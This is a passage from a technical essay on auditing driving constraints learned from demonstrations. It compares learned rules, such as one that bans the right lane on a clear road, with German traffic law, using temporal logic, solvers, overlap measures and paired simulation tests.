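The law does not define "now and then", so the standard has to. Suppose the auditors decide that the exception applies if the car would catch up with a vehicle in the right lane within 20 seconds. A car at 130 km/h gains about 13.9 m per second on a truck at 80 km/h, so the truck may be up to 278 m ahead. If they choose 60 seconds, it may be up to 833 m ahead, which is beyond the 500 m range in the motorway rule's data. The car could then be driving lawfully because of a truck that is missing from the data.

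Leaving an exception out of the written rule also causes errors. *Evaluation of The Recorded Trajectories in the Greater Munich Area*, a Munich master's thesis (Ahmed, 2025), counted vehicles on two city streets as violating a rule if they left the right lane for more than 30 seconds. But section 7(3) of the StVO lets cars choose freely among marked lanes in towns, except on motorways. Judged by the thesis's standard, a learned rule that allowed free lane choice would seem to be missing a prohibition.

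### Traffic rules in temporal logic

A program can check a standard automatically if someone writes it as formulas. Many researchers use *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". In the version that Maierhofer and colleagues use, $G$ means "at every moment from now on" and $O$ means "at some moment in the past", optionally within a time window. Their safe-distance rule, slightly simplified, is

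$$G\big(\text{same lane}\wedge\text{vehicle ahead}\wedge\neg O_{[0,\,3\text{ s}]}(\text{cut-in begins})\Rightarrow\text{safe distance}\big)$$

In words, a car must always keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. The exception is part of the rule's premise, as in Esterle and colleagues' procedure.

Maierhofer and colleagues worked in four steps. They collected the relevant passages from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, then restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Next they defined the measurable conditions, and finally they combined these into formulas. They define the safe distance as

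$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}+v\,t_d$$

Here $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, $a$ and $a_{\text{lead}}$ are how hard each can brake (set to 10 m/s² and 10.5 m/s²), and $t_d$ is the car's reaction time (set to 0.3 seconds).

If both vehicles drive at 120 km/h and the reaction time is short, the safe distance is 12.6 m, so the motorway rule's minimum of 18.83 m is more than strict enough. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, the safe distance is 36 m and the minimum is far too low. The minimum is also too low for a car at 130 km/h behind a truck at 80 km/h, where the safe distance is 53 m even with the short reaction time. The standard therefore has to state whose reaction time it assumes.

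Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, almost all of them from highD, against these rules:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limit | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary hard braking | 94.9% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| No stopping, no reversing or U-turns, emergency lane kept free | 100% each |
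| All of the above | 36.6% |

The individual violation rates add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule. Fewer than 2% could therefore have broken more than one, so the speeders and the tailgaters were almost entirely different vehicles. Trucks might explain this, because they have a lower speed limit and tend to leave longer gaps, but Maierhofer and colleagues do not split the results by vehicle type. Each recording lasted only seconds, and longer ones would probably show fewer fully compliant vehicles.

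Esterle and colleagues also measured compliance in recordings of merging traffic. In the German recordings, drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time. This is consistent with the 37% of vehicles in highD, because a vehicle that is too close for one second counts as a violator but adds little to the share of time. About a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

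Esterle and colleagues suggest also using such figures to find badly formalised rules, because a formula that nearly everyone breaks is probably wrong. Auditors can therefore check the demonstrations against a draft standard and reread any rule that almost nobody obeys.

Neither study measured how many drivers keep right. Maierhofer and colleagues' published table has no such rule, and Esterle and colleagues analysed the legal text but left the formula for later work. Following their procedure, it might be

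$$G\big(\text{motorway}\wedge\neg\text{dense}\wedge\neg\text{overtaking}\wedge\neg(\text{3+ lanes}\wedge\text{vehicles to the right now and then})\Rightarrow\text{rightmost lane}\big)$$

A second formula has to keep the car out of the lanes further left when the middle-lane exception applies. Esterle and colleagues summarise this as keeping out of the leftmost lane. That is right for three lanes but too lenient for four, where the car also may not legally use the third lane from the right.

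"Dense" also needs a numerical definition, and Esterle and colleagues found none that a self-driving car could use. For their rule against passing on the right, they called traffic dense if at least eight other vehicles were within 20 m. On a three-lane road, that is about one vehicle per 13 m of lane, which is a traffic jam. An auditor who used this threshold in the keep-right rule would wrongly count drivers as breaking the rule when they stay left in heavy but moving traffic.

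*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, later extended the approach to German junctions. *MakSafe* (2026) criticises many existing checks for testing separate moments without modelling the space that vehicles continuously occupy. Writing formulas for a whole traffic code remains laborious, and researchers often start with a subset, as Manas and colleagues note.

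Language models can help with the drafting. *TR2MTL* (2024) used one to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. Given 19 worked examples, the model correctly translated 12 of the rules into a logic programming language. It got 15 right when the prompt made it first describe the traffic scene and the unstated background facts. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and newer ones may do better, but a lawyer still needs to check each formula, because a formula can look precise and still be wrong.

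### Asking people to judge driving

The law doesn't cover everything that people expect of a driver. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) collected people's judgements directly. The team, mostly from the self-driving company Motional, simulated 92 traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. They showed 65 people pairs of videos of the same scene and asked which car drove more reasonably, collecting 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

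Before that, experts had written 14 rules, such as "avoid collisions with vehicles" and "stay in lane", and ranked most of them in a rulebook. They did this without seeing the answers, and auditors should write a reference standard the same way. Under the rulebook, the better car is the one whose most serious violation is of the less important rule. If both cars' worst violations are of the same rule, the car with the milder violation is better. Helou and colleagues then trained several machine-learning models on the answers, using the same 14 rules as inputs.

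The rulebook could rank 1,564 of the pairs and agreed with the crowd's overall verdict on 78.9% of them. The best trained model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), reached 82.3% on all pairs, and a simple decision tree reached 76.4%. The median participant agreed with the overall verdict 84.1% of the time. So experts who wrote down their expectations in advance did about as well as readable models fitted to the data.

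The trained models also made a serious error that the rulebook ruled out. In one scene, the choice was between a car that hit a pedestrian and one that hit a vehicle. Of 34 participants, 29 preferred the car that hit the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that car higher, but the random forest ranked the car that hit the pedestrian higher.

However, the answers also revealed faults in the experts' rules. One rule required so much distance from pedestrians on the pavement that it favoured a car that changed lanes to keep that distance, and none of the 14 people who saw that pair agreed. The experts had also left out a rule about giving way at pedestrian crossings. In another pair, all 14 participants preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed very close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook favoured the second car because it ranks staying on the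 correct side of the road above keeping clear of other vehicles, however small the violation.

For about a fifth of the pairs, the larger group made up no more than 70% of the participants. A standard should mark such cases as open, because there is no consensus for it to match.

The study covered only sunny weather on two small maps without traffic lights, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. Its participants had learned their driving habits on North American roads. The results support asking people about a draft standard, but they cannot be used to infer what drivers in Germany think about the middle lane.

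### Does the law or the driver decide?

People disagree about what should count as intended when the written standard and the demonstrations conflict.

One side holds that the law or the designers' written statement determines which behaviour is intended. Only 36.6% of the vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' test obeyed every rule, so if we inferred intent from how people drive, tailgating would count as intended. That inference would also be circular, because the demonstrations that produced a suspect clause would be used as evidence for it. A written statement can be wrong, but a court or a regulator can read it and object. Maierhofer and colleagues also argue that self-driving cars can obey the rules without disrupting traffic, because they react faster than people.

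Others reply that designers learn constraints from people because they cannot write down everything people know. Judged against an incomplete standard, every unwritten courtesy would then count as a false prohibition. Following the law takes knowledge that isn't written in it, as Zin and colleagues point out. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) add that drivers bend rules slightly to keep traffic flowing, and that a self-driving car can disturb traffic if it ignores this. The crowd's corrections to the experts' rulebook show that ordinary drivers know things that a careful written standard leaves out.

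But those corrections came from people who were asked to judge driving, not from recordings of how they drove. Someone who tailgates every morning may still call a tailgater unreasonable, so demonstrations are good evidence of what people do but much weaker evidence of what they would approve of. When a learned rule conflicts with the standard, the demonstrations give auditors a reason to question the standard, but they should change it only with independent support, such as a survey, accident data or a court decision.

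In the lane case, this leaves little to dispute on a clear two-lane motorway, where the law is plain. The drivers' habits deserve more weight on a three-lane road with occasional trucks, because the law there depends on a phrase it does not define.

### Sorting what the audit finds

With a standard in place, auditors can sort each finding into one of four groups. A finding is *wanted* if the standard calls for it, and *harmless* if the standard leaves the matter open and nobody is worse off. It is *harmful* if it breaks the standard or puts someone at risk. It is *disputed* if the standard is vague or doesn't address it, or if informed people disagree about it.

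| Effect of the motorway rule | Group |
|---|---|
| The car keeps some distance from the vehicle ahead | Wanted, though the distance may be too short |
| The car stays below 171 km/h where there is no speed limit | Harmless |
| The car stays in the middle of three lanes, with a truck to the right every few hundred metres | Harmless |
| The same, with a truck every two kilometres | Disputed |
| The car stays in the left of two lanes on a clear road | Harmful |
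| The car avoids slowing below 74 km/h as it nears a queue | Harmful |

The last two differ greatly in severity, so auditors should rank the harmful findings as well. German traffic fines also vary with severity. In 2019, the regional publisher CNV-Medien listed a fine of 15 euros for failing to keep right, rising to 80 euros and a penalty point if the driver held somebody up.

Neither the auditors nor the team that trained the learner should settle the disputed findings, because both have seen the rule and the team benefits if it passes the audit. Who should decide depends on the question. Traffic lawyers can say how courts read "now and then", and the authority that licenses the vehicle can choose a number if the courts have not. The manufacturer can decide what affects only the people in the car, such as how gently it changes lanes.

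A public authority should make any choice that shifts delay or danger onto other road users. It can consult a crowd, as Helou and colleagues did, but it should choose the participants differently. Everyone in that study had to have driven more than 20,000 miles, which excluded people who only walk or cycle.

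## Reading the learned rule and comparing it with the standard

Once the standard is complete and dated, the auditors can open the learned rule and compare it with the standard without driving a car, even in simulation. They put the rule into a readable form, simplify it and check what its features mean. Then they search by computer for situations in which the rule and the standard disagree.

### Getting the rule into readable form

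The tree behind the motorway rule converts directly into clauses. Scobee and Sastry's program produces a list of forbidden states, which is just as exact but can run to thousands of entries. Baert and colleagues point out that such a list can be condensed into a formula by inductive logic programming, which searches for compact logical rules that fit a set of examples. Rules about order or duration need temporal logic, because a clause about a single moment cannot express a rule allowing a car three seconds to restore its distance after another vehicle cuts in.

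Even a rule in a readable language can be hard to understand. In the program that AMRL learned from a joystick driver, one condition for slowing down subtracts the positions of two vehicles, one on the left and one on the right, from the position of the vehicle ahead. The units are consistent, but the result depends on where along the road the measuring starts. It is −250 m when the vehicle ahead is at 250 m, the left one at 300 m and the right one at 200 m, and −550 m when all three are 300 m further on. The program compares the result with −557 m, apparently using a logistic curve instead of a sharp limit. If so, moving the same traffic 300 m along the road raises the probability that the condition holds from 2% to 48%.

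### Constraints inside neural networks

If a neural constraint depends on only two features, a plot can show all of it, which is useful because the constraint has no clauses to read. Gaurav and colleagues plotted a constraint learned from the highD dataset over a car's speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. The boundary was at about 60 to 80 m for a speed of 20 m/s and 125 to 150 m for 40 m/s, so the constraint requires a gap of three to four seconds.

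An auditor can see from the plot that the learned minimum gap is strict, since cars in highD follow at about half that gap or less on average. The two older methods that Gaurav and colleagues tested for comparison also penalised some very large gaps, which nobody would want to forbid.

Their lane-change plot uses data from exiD, another collection of German motorway recordings, and shows a car's sideways speed against its distance from the centre of the lane it is moving into. The constraint forbids moving away from that lane, as one would hope. But at a distance of 10 m it allows only cars moving towards the lane at 1 m/s or more, so a car that drives straight on while waiting for a gap breaks the constraint. The constraint is soft, so it tolerates some of this. The motorway rule forbids sideways speeds above about 1 m/s, so a car that had to obey both rules would have no permitted sideways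 speed at that distance.

Plots become less useful as the number of features grows. Ten features give 45 pairs, and each plot has to hold the other eight features at fixed values. For example, the last motorway clause appears in a plot of the two left-lane distances only if the auditor places the car in the right lane with no vehicle within 219.6 m behind it. An auditor who placed a follower at 100 m would miss the problem.

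The alternative is to extract a rule from the network. For the map with the forbidden area, Baert and colleagues used a network designed for this. Its first layer draws ten straight boundaries, its second combines them into 25 "and" conditions, and its third joins these with "or". The network weights the combinations, so the formula simplifies what the network computes. Baert and colleagues report how well the learned area matches the true one, but not how often the formula and the network agree.

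Auditors also need to know the extracted rule's *fidelity*, the share of situations in which it gives the same verdict as the network. If the agent trains on the network's output and the formula has a fidelity of 98%, an audit of the formula could miss a lane preference that affects the network's verdicts in the other 2% of situations.

Some constraints suit neither approach. In *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024) trained a network to score whole candidate paths from a numerical description of the scene that another network had learned. The numbers in that description have no names, so an auditor can only try the constraint on example scenes. A score of 1 means acceptable and 0 means a violation, the reverse of the scale in Gaurav and colleagues' plots. An auditor who confuses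 the two scales will mistake every prohibited path for a permitted one. The auditor can check which way the scale runs by scoring a path that obviously ends in a collision.

Asking a language model to state a constraint it has learned is not a reliable shortcut. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to avoid five ingredients and then testing whether it could report them. Training with rewards impaired its ability to report them more than training on examples did.

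### Simplifying the rule and checking its features

Every long clause in the motorway rule requires a sideways speed between −0.95 and 0.96 m/s. The short clauses already forbid all other values, so this condition makes no difference. Neither do the lower limit of 2.02 m on the distance to the right edge or the upper limits of 500 m, which is the sensor's range. Without them, the last clause shrinks from nine inequalities to four:

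$$d_{\text{right}}<4.65\ \wedge\ p_0\ge 325.83\ \wedge\ p_1\ge 219.6\ \wedge\ p_3>344.91$$

In this form it is easy to recognise as a ban on the right lane when the road is clear.

Simplifying can also expose errors. One clause appears to require the vehicle behind on the left to be both at least and at most 325.83 m away. Only that exact distance meets both conditions, so the clause would almost never have been true in training, and the pruning step should have deleted it. The clause is most likely a misprint, so auditors should work from the file that the training program used instead of a typeset formula.

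For each feature, they then write down

- what it measures, and from which point to which
- its unit
- which direction counts as positive
- what value it takes when there is nothing to measure

For the motorway rule, the published sources leave some of these open, including where the road edge is.

Next, a text search lists every clause that mentions a feature the standard restricts. Under the standard in the previous section, the distance to the vehicle behind must never by itself make a lane forbidden. Nine of the 16 printed clauses mention a vehicle behind, so they need a closer look.

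The search also found no clause that mentions $p_2$ or $p_5$, the vehicles in the lane to the right. Under German law, a driver's right to stay in the middle lane depends on those vehicles, so the rule cannot distinguish a driver who may stay there from one who has to move over.

### How well people check rules by eye

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge a rule by reading its clauses. Each of 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems), judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag. Each case paired a map with a rule that limited where the blue team's robots could go. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game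 for blue and, if not, whether blue could lose or no plan could obey the rule at all.

Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the experts were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The rules were shown as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

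Participants usually recognised a good rule, but when a rule allowed blue to lose, they approved it more often than they rejected it. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

The motorway rule is easier to read in one respect, because its clauses describe single moments. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people who knew temporal logic judged single examples. Those people did better, though they too had more trouble with the negative cases. The 2023 experiment is also weaker evidence about whether people notice a rule that forbids too much, because its worst errors involved rules that were too lax. Even so, Baert and colleagues left out a condition when describing their own clause.

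Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's performance by having them work through examples. One group had to draw routes that obeyed the rule before answering. A second group also learned immediately whether each route obeyed it. A control group only answered. The groups scored 66%, 67% and 62%, in that order, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rule.

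One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the rule would stop it, which is a good habit for an auditor. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could similarly find edge cases and show them to people automatically.

Tools of this kind exist, but there is little evidence that they help. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates example behaviours for a formula so that its writer can see what it actually means. The team used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic scenarios and found it useful despite their background in logic, but they did not compare it with working unaided.

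In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic successfully matched temporal-logic queries to descriptions of an agent's behaviour. But they chose from only four options per question, which is much easier than working out everything a rule allows.

Auditors can also test the people who review a rule. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned readability experiment that includes a specification with one deliberately wrong clause, to catch people who answer from memory. The experiment has no results yet, but an audit could use the same method by giving reviewers a copy of the motorway rule with the minimum distance changed from 18.83 m to 1.883 m. If a reviewer approves that copy, their approval of the real rule is little evidence that it is correct.

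### Asking a solver for a disagreement

An *SMT solver* is a program that takes a set of logical and numerical conditions and looks for values that satisfy all of them. If there are none, it can often prove that. Write $L(x)$ for "state $x$ breaks the learned rule" and $I(x)$ for "state $x$ breaks the intended constraint". A false prohibition is then any solution of

$$L(x)\wedge\neg I(x)$$

and a missed prohibition is any solution of

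$$\neg L(x)\wedge I(x)$$

The solver returns a state, called a *witness*, which anyone can check by inserting its numbers into both rules. If neither query has a solution, the two rules are equivalent. The same technique can confirm a simplification by searching for a state that the long and short versions of the rule treat differently and finding none.

Unless the queries include further conditions, a solver may return a car that is 2 m from the right edge and 300 m from the left, so the auditors have to describe what a real road looks like. They should also query each clause separately, requiring all the other clauses to be false. Otherwise the solver may keep returning variations on one fault.

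A harder problem arises when the standard depends on quantities the rule doesn't contain. For example, a truck beyond the sensor's range may make it lawful to stay in the middle lane. Auditors can search for such cases by using a solver to look for two situations that have identical values for the rule's features but differ in what the law allows. If the solver finds a pair, no rule that uses only these features can be right about both, however its clauses are adjusted.

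A similar query tests features that should not matter. The auditors ask for two states, one allowed and one forbidden, that differ only in the distance to the vehicle behind while the car stays in its lane.

If the rule involves time, the solver has to find a whole trip instead of a single state. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for this. The method splits a formula into a tree of cases to check whether any behaviour can satisfy it, and covers formulas whose time windows have a fixed end, such as "within three seconds".

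### One lawful state that the motorway rule forbids

Take a car at 33 m/s, or 119 km/h, in the right lane of a three-lane motorway. It is not moving sideways. The nearest vehicles in its own lane are 300 m behind and 400 m ahead, and the nearest in the lane to its left are 400 m away in both directions. Let the car be 2.5 m from the right edge and 9 m from the left. The law allows the right lane in any traffic, and nobody is close, so $I(x)$ is false. The printed clauses give these results:

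| Clauses | What would make them true | Value here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed (2) | Below −0.95 or above 0.96 m/s | 0 m/s | False |
| Forward speed (2) | Below 20.67 or above 47.47 m/s | 33 m/s | False |
| Own-lane distances (2) | $p_1$ or $p_4$ below 18.83 m | 300 m, 400 m | False |
| Road edges (2) | $d_{\text{left}}$ below 4.42 m or $d_{\text{right}}$ below 2.02 m | 9 m, 2.5 m | False |
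| Second lane (4) | $d_{\text{right}}$ at least 4.65 m, and more | 2.5 m | False |
| Right lane, vehicle close ahead (3) | $p_4$ below 26.81 or 29.48 m, and more | 400 m | False |
| Last clause (1) | $d_{\text{right}}<4.65$, $p_0\ge325.83$, $p_1\ge219.6$, $p_3>344.91$ | 2.5, 400, 300, 400 m | **True** |

Only the last clause is true, and it makes this state forbidden. The numbering of the neighbours is uncertain, but swapping the vehicles ahead with those behind gives the same result here.

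The position of the road edge affects the result. If the map includes a hard shoulder 2.5 m wide, the same car is 5 m from the edge, and the clauses for the second lane apply instead. None of them is true in this traffic, so the rule allows the car to stay where it is. Auditors therefore have to settle the definitions before they run the solver.

If the vehicle behind comes closer, from 300 m to 200 m, the last clause becomes false and the rule allows the right lane again. Only the distance has changed, and under the standard that distance must not decide the matter by itself.

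The rule misses a prohibition when a car is alone on the same road in the middle lane, 6 m from the right edge and 5.5 m from the left. No clause is true, so the rule allows the car to stay there, but the law requires it to keep right. If the car moves into the right lane, the last clause forbids its new position. On an empty three-lane motorway, the rule therefore reverses the law for the middle and right lanes.

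### How much overlap is enough

Witnesses show that two rules differ, but not by how much. Let $F$ be the set of states that the learned rule forbids and $G$ the set that the intended constraint forbids. With $|\cdot|$ for the size of a set, four common measures are

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|F\cap G|}{|F\cup G|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap G|}{|F|}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap G|}{|G|}\qquad \text{false-prohibition rate}=\frac{|F\setminus G|}{|\text{allowed states}|}$$

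Overlap, also called *intersection over union*, is the score used in the maze and map experiments. Precision is the share of the rule's prohibitions that are intended, and recall is the share of the intended prohibitions that the rule contains. The false-prohibition rate is the share of states meant to be allowed that the rule forbids.

All four depend on how one measures size. Researchers often use area or volume, which gives every part of the feature space equal weight. If the road is 11.5 m wide and every distance runs from 0 to 500 m, the last motorway clause covers only 1.4% of the combinations of its four features by this measure, yet it applies to every car in the right lane of an empty motorway.

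Volume also depends on arbitrary limits, such as the sensor's range. Distances of at least 325.83 m make up 35% of a 500 m range but 67% of a 1,000 m range, so a longer range would change the score even if the rule stayed the same.

A high overlap with the standard can be misleading. For example, a learned rule could contain every intended prohibition but also forbid driving in the right lane when the road is clear.

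| | By volume | By driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Both forbid | 57% | 2% |
| Only the learned rule forbids | 3% | 30% |
| Both allow | 40% | 68% |
| **Overlap** | **0.95** | **0.06** |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False-prohibition rate | 7% | 31% |

Both columns compare the same learned rule with the same standard. The two look almost identical when measured by volume, but a car that drives normally would spend 30% of its time in states that the learned rule wrongly forbids. Auditors should therefore weight each state by how often it occurs.

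A simulated car that follows the standard in many kinds of traffic, including the empty roads missing from the recordings, is a better source of weights than the demonstrations alone. A one-class tree fits its boxes around what the demonstrators did, so hardly any recorded driving falls outside them. If the weights come only from that driving, the false-prohibition rate will be close to zero however bad the rule is.

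Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use a weighted measure for formulas in temporal logic. It is the probability that two formulas give different verdicts on a randomly drawn behaviour:

$$\text{err}_{\mathcal D}(\varphi_H,\varphi_T)=\Pr_{w\sim\mathcal D}\big[\varphi_H\text{ and }\varphi_T\text{ disagree on }w\big]$$

Here $\varphi_H$ is the learned formula, $\varphi_T$ is the intended one, and $\mathcal D$ describes how often each behaviour $w$ occurs. Auditors can estimate this error by sampling behaviours from $\mathcal D$. If the two formulas disagreed on 1% of behaviours, a random sample of 300 would contain no disagreements only about 5% of the time, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. Such a result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the error is below 1%.

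A car seldom approaches a standing queue, so the rule's minimum speed of 74 km/h adds little to any weighted average, but it could cause a serious crash. The weighted figures are a guide to how often the rule is wrong, and auditors have to judge separately how bad each error is.

### Letting language models read the rule

Language models can now help read rules. In one example from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a model read a formula that limited a simulated car's speed to 120 during the first 20 seconds. It inferred how to break the limit and succeeded on its first attempt by proposing full throttle and no braking. An auditor could similarly ask a model for states that a learned rule wrongly forbids, and easily catch bad suggestions by inserting the numbers into the rule. The model's failure to find such a state doesn't prove that none exists, though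 a solver can prove this.

A model can also translate a formula into English and compare it with the standard. If the model has already seen the standard, its translation may be biased toward it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the work between two models. The first describes the formula in plain English without seeing the requirement it should meet. The second compares this description with the requirement without seeing the formula.

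The test used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, including some mismatched pairs. Each method's score was the average of how often it accepted correct pairs and how often it rejected faulty ones. A single model given both the requirement and the formal statement scored between 80% and 84%, depending on the formal language. When it was also given a list of harmless rewordings and typical errors, it scored 83% to 89%. The divided method scored 88% to 93%.

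Most of this improvement came from fewer false alarms. In one of the four languages, the divided method caught 88% of the faulty statements, while the single model with the list caught 96%. An auditor who cares more about finding faults than about avoiding false alarms could run both and investigate any statement that either rejects.

The advantage also shrank with better models. In a variant where the comparing model could also see the formula, the strongest model gained almost nothing from dividing the task. The tests used short programs and competition mathematics, so it is unclear how well either approach would handle driving rules.

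### When the standard may be wrong

A learned rule can also disagree with the standard because the standard is flawed. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) reports an experiment in which people wrote down rules for placing objects and also demonstrated them. Most participants did not think their written rules captured what they had intended. Each of the 12 rules the researchers looked for appeared in more participants' demonstrations than in their written rules.

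No computation can settle such a case, because, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out for software, only the user knows what the user meant. But a computer can choose a good question. Roy and Huang's program keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the answers so far, up to a certain size. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two formulas from the list.
2. Find a behaviour that one accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, they are equivalent, so drop one of them.
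3. Otherwise, ask a person whether this behaviour is acceptable.
4. Delete every formula that disagrees with the answer.

In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. The program had two candidate formulas, and the looser one required only that a delivery eventually follow each pickup. The program's query described a robot that made two pickups and then one delivery. The answer was that this was unacceptable, which eliminated the looser formula.

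In tests with 36 target formulas, the program started from ten labelled examples and then needed about six questions on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. When it compared every remaining formula, it found the right one each time. Another program answered the questions in place of a person, so the tests do not show how often real people would answer wrongly.

In an audit, the two formulas can be the learned rule and the draft standard. The auditors can turn the motorway witness into a short animation of a car in the right lane with no other vehicle within 300 m. They can then ask traffic lawyers who have not seen the rule whether the car may stay there, which is a much easier question to answer than whether a formula with 16 clauses is correct.

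## Testing how agents behave under the rule

Comparing a rule with the standard shows which situations the rule gets wrong, but not how a car will behave under the rule. That depends partly on the reward. A ban on the right lane changes nothing for a car that would have kept left anyway. The budget also matters, because a car with a generous one can incur the cost of the last motorway clause for much of a trip. So does the optimiser, the program that searches for a good policy. If training goes badly, it may never find a policy that changes lanes to avoid the cost. Behaviour also depends on traffic, because the motorway clause never applies in a simulator full of vehicles.

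Agents whose rules look alike can still behave differently. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, separately trained eight agents on CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A program then summarised each agent's behaviour as rules such as "in this kind of situation, push left". It divided each of the four measured quantities into four ranges, giving 256 kinds of situation. It kept a rule if the agent had taken the same action at least eight times in that kind of situation, and in at least 70% of cases.

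The overlap between two agents' sets of rules averaged 0.56 across all 28 pairs. In one pair that Liu examined more closely, the overlap was 0.58, and the rules specified the same action in all 77 kinds of situation that both sets covered. But when Liu gave both agents the same 10,000 fresh states, half of them from each agent's own runs, they chose the same action in only 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the states that one agent had reached, the other pushed in one direction almost every time, while the first split its pushes about evenly between the two directions.

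This is a small result from one pair of agents on one simple task. The coarse ranges may explain part of it, since two agents can on average follow the same rule for a kind of situation and still act differently in most of the individual states within it. The rules also describe what the agents did, whereas a constraint limits what they may do. So the study doesn't show that similar constraints lead to different behaviour, but it is a good reason to test behaviour even when the overlap is high.

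In another of Liu's experiments, which comes closer to constraints, the agents trained again, and wherever one of an agent's own rules applied, the agent could take only the action that rule specified. Three of the eight agents improved and five got worse, and the average score fell from 327 to 272 out of 500. One agent dropped from 500 to 96. When Liu switched its rules off after training, the same network scored 486, so enforcing the rules caused nearly all of the loss, rather than what the agent had learned. Switching off the rules did not help another agent, which had dropped from 500 to 182 and scored 128 without them. Auditors should therefore test a trained car with its rule on and off. If it still avoids the right lane with the rule off, the preference has become part of its policy, and deleting the clause from the formula will not remove it.

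In the same experiment, the program updated the rules every 50 attempts, using behaviour that the rules had already restricted. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules resulted from enforcing the rules, and the program never withdrew a rule. Similarly, recordings of a car that obeys a ban on the right lane will show it never using that lane, but that is not evidence that the ban is correct.

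### Removing the suspect clause

To find out what a clause does, auditors compare cars that differ only in the rule they follow:

| Version of the rule | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No rule | What the reward and the simulator lead to by themselves |
| Full rule | The behaviour to be explained |
| Full rule without the suspect clause | Whether the behaviour depends on that clause |
| Suspect clause alone | Whether that clause is enough to cause the behaviour |

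The last version matters because clauses can duplicate each other. The motorway rule also forbids cars from driving within 2.02 m of the right road edge, which may rule out the middle of a narrow right lane. If it does, cars will avoid that lane with or without the last clause. An auditor who only removed the last clause would then see no change and might wrongly conclude that the clause doesn't keep cars out of the lane.

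The budget can also mislead auditors. Suppose a car may incur a cost of up to 10 per trip, and incurs 8 of it when the last clause applies, leaving 2 for everything else. Once the auditors remove that clause, the car can use all 10 for following too closely, so tailgating increases and the clause appears to have been preventing it. Auditors can detect this by counting the cost of each clause separately, or avoid it by setting the budget to zero, provided the car can obey the whole rule.

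Auditors can either train the cars or use a planner, a program that searches for the best route through a given scene. In a short scene with few possible actions, a planner can compare every option, so its result doesn't depend on luck in training. Training is slower and noisier, but it shows what the finished product would do. It makes sense to plan first, to find out which behavior the rule rewards, and then train several cars on each version of the rule to see whether they learn that behavior.

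The reward must not favour any lane. In the simulator that Baert and colleagues used, the goal is the recorded vehicle's final state, which includes its lane, so the reward would draw the car toward that lane. Auditors can replace this goal with a finish line across the whole road. They also need similar traffic in every lane, because a slow truck makes its lane less rewarding for a car trying to finish quickly.

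With a neutral reward, even a tiny penalty can decide which lane the car chooses, so the test is good at detecting a preference but can't measure its strength. To measure that, auditors can raise the reward for the right lane in small steps until the car goes back to it. If that takes 3 extra points per trip, the rule affects this choice as much as a 3-point bonus for the left lane. If the rule is a hard constraint, the car never goes back, however large the reward.

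### Paired scenes

Cars change lanes for many reasons, so counting how often they use each lane doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. A paired test avoids this problem by running each scene twice and changing only the suspect feature.

One test varies the distance to the vehicle behind, which under the standard must never by itself determine which lane the car may use. The car starts in the right lane, with the left lane clear for 400 m in both directions. The vehicle behind is 300 m away in one version of the scene, where the last clause applies, and 200 m away in the other, where it does not. That vehicle matches the car's speed in both versions, and everything else is identical, including the simulator's random numbers. From one pair to the next, the auditors vary the speeds, the road width and the distance to the vehicle ahead, as long as no other clause starts to apply.

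Here is an invented result for 200 pairs:

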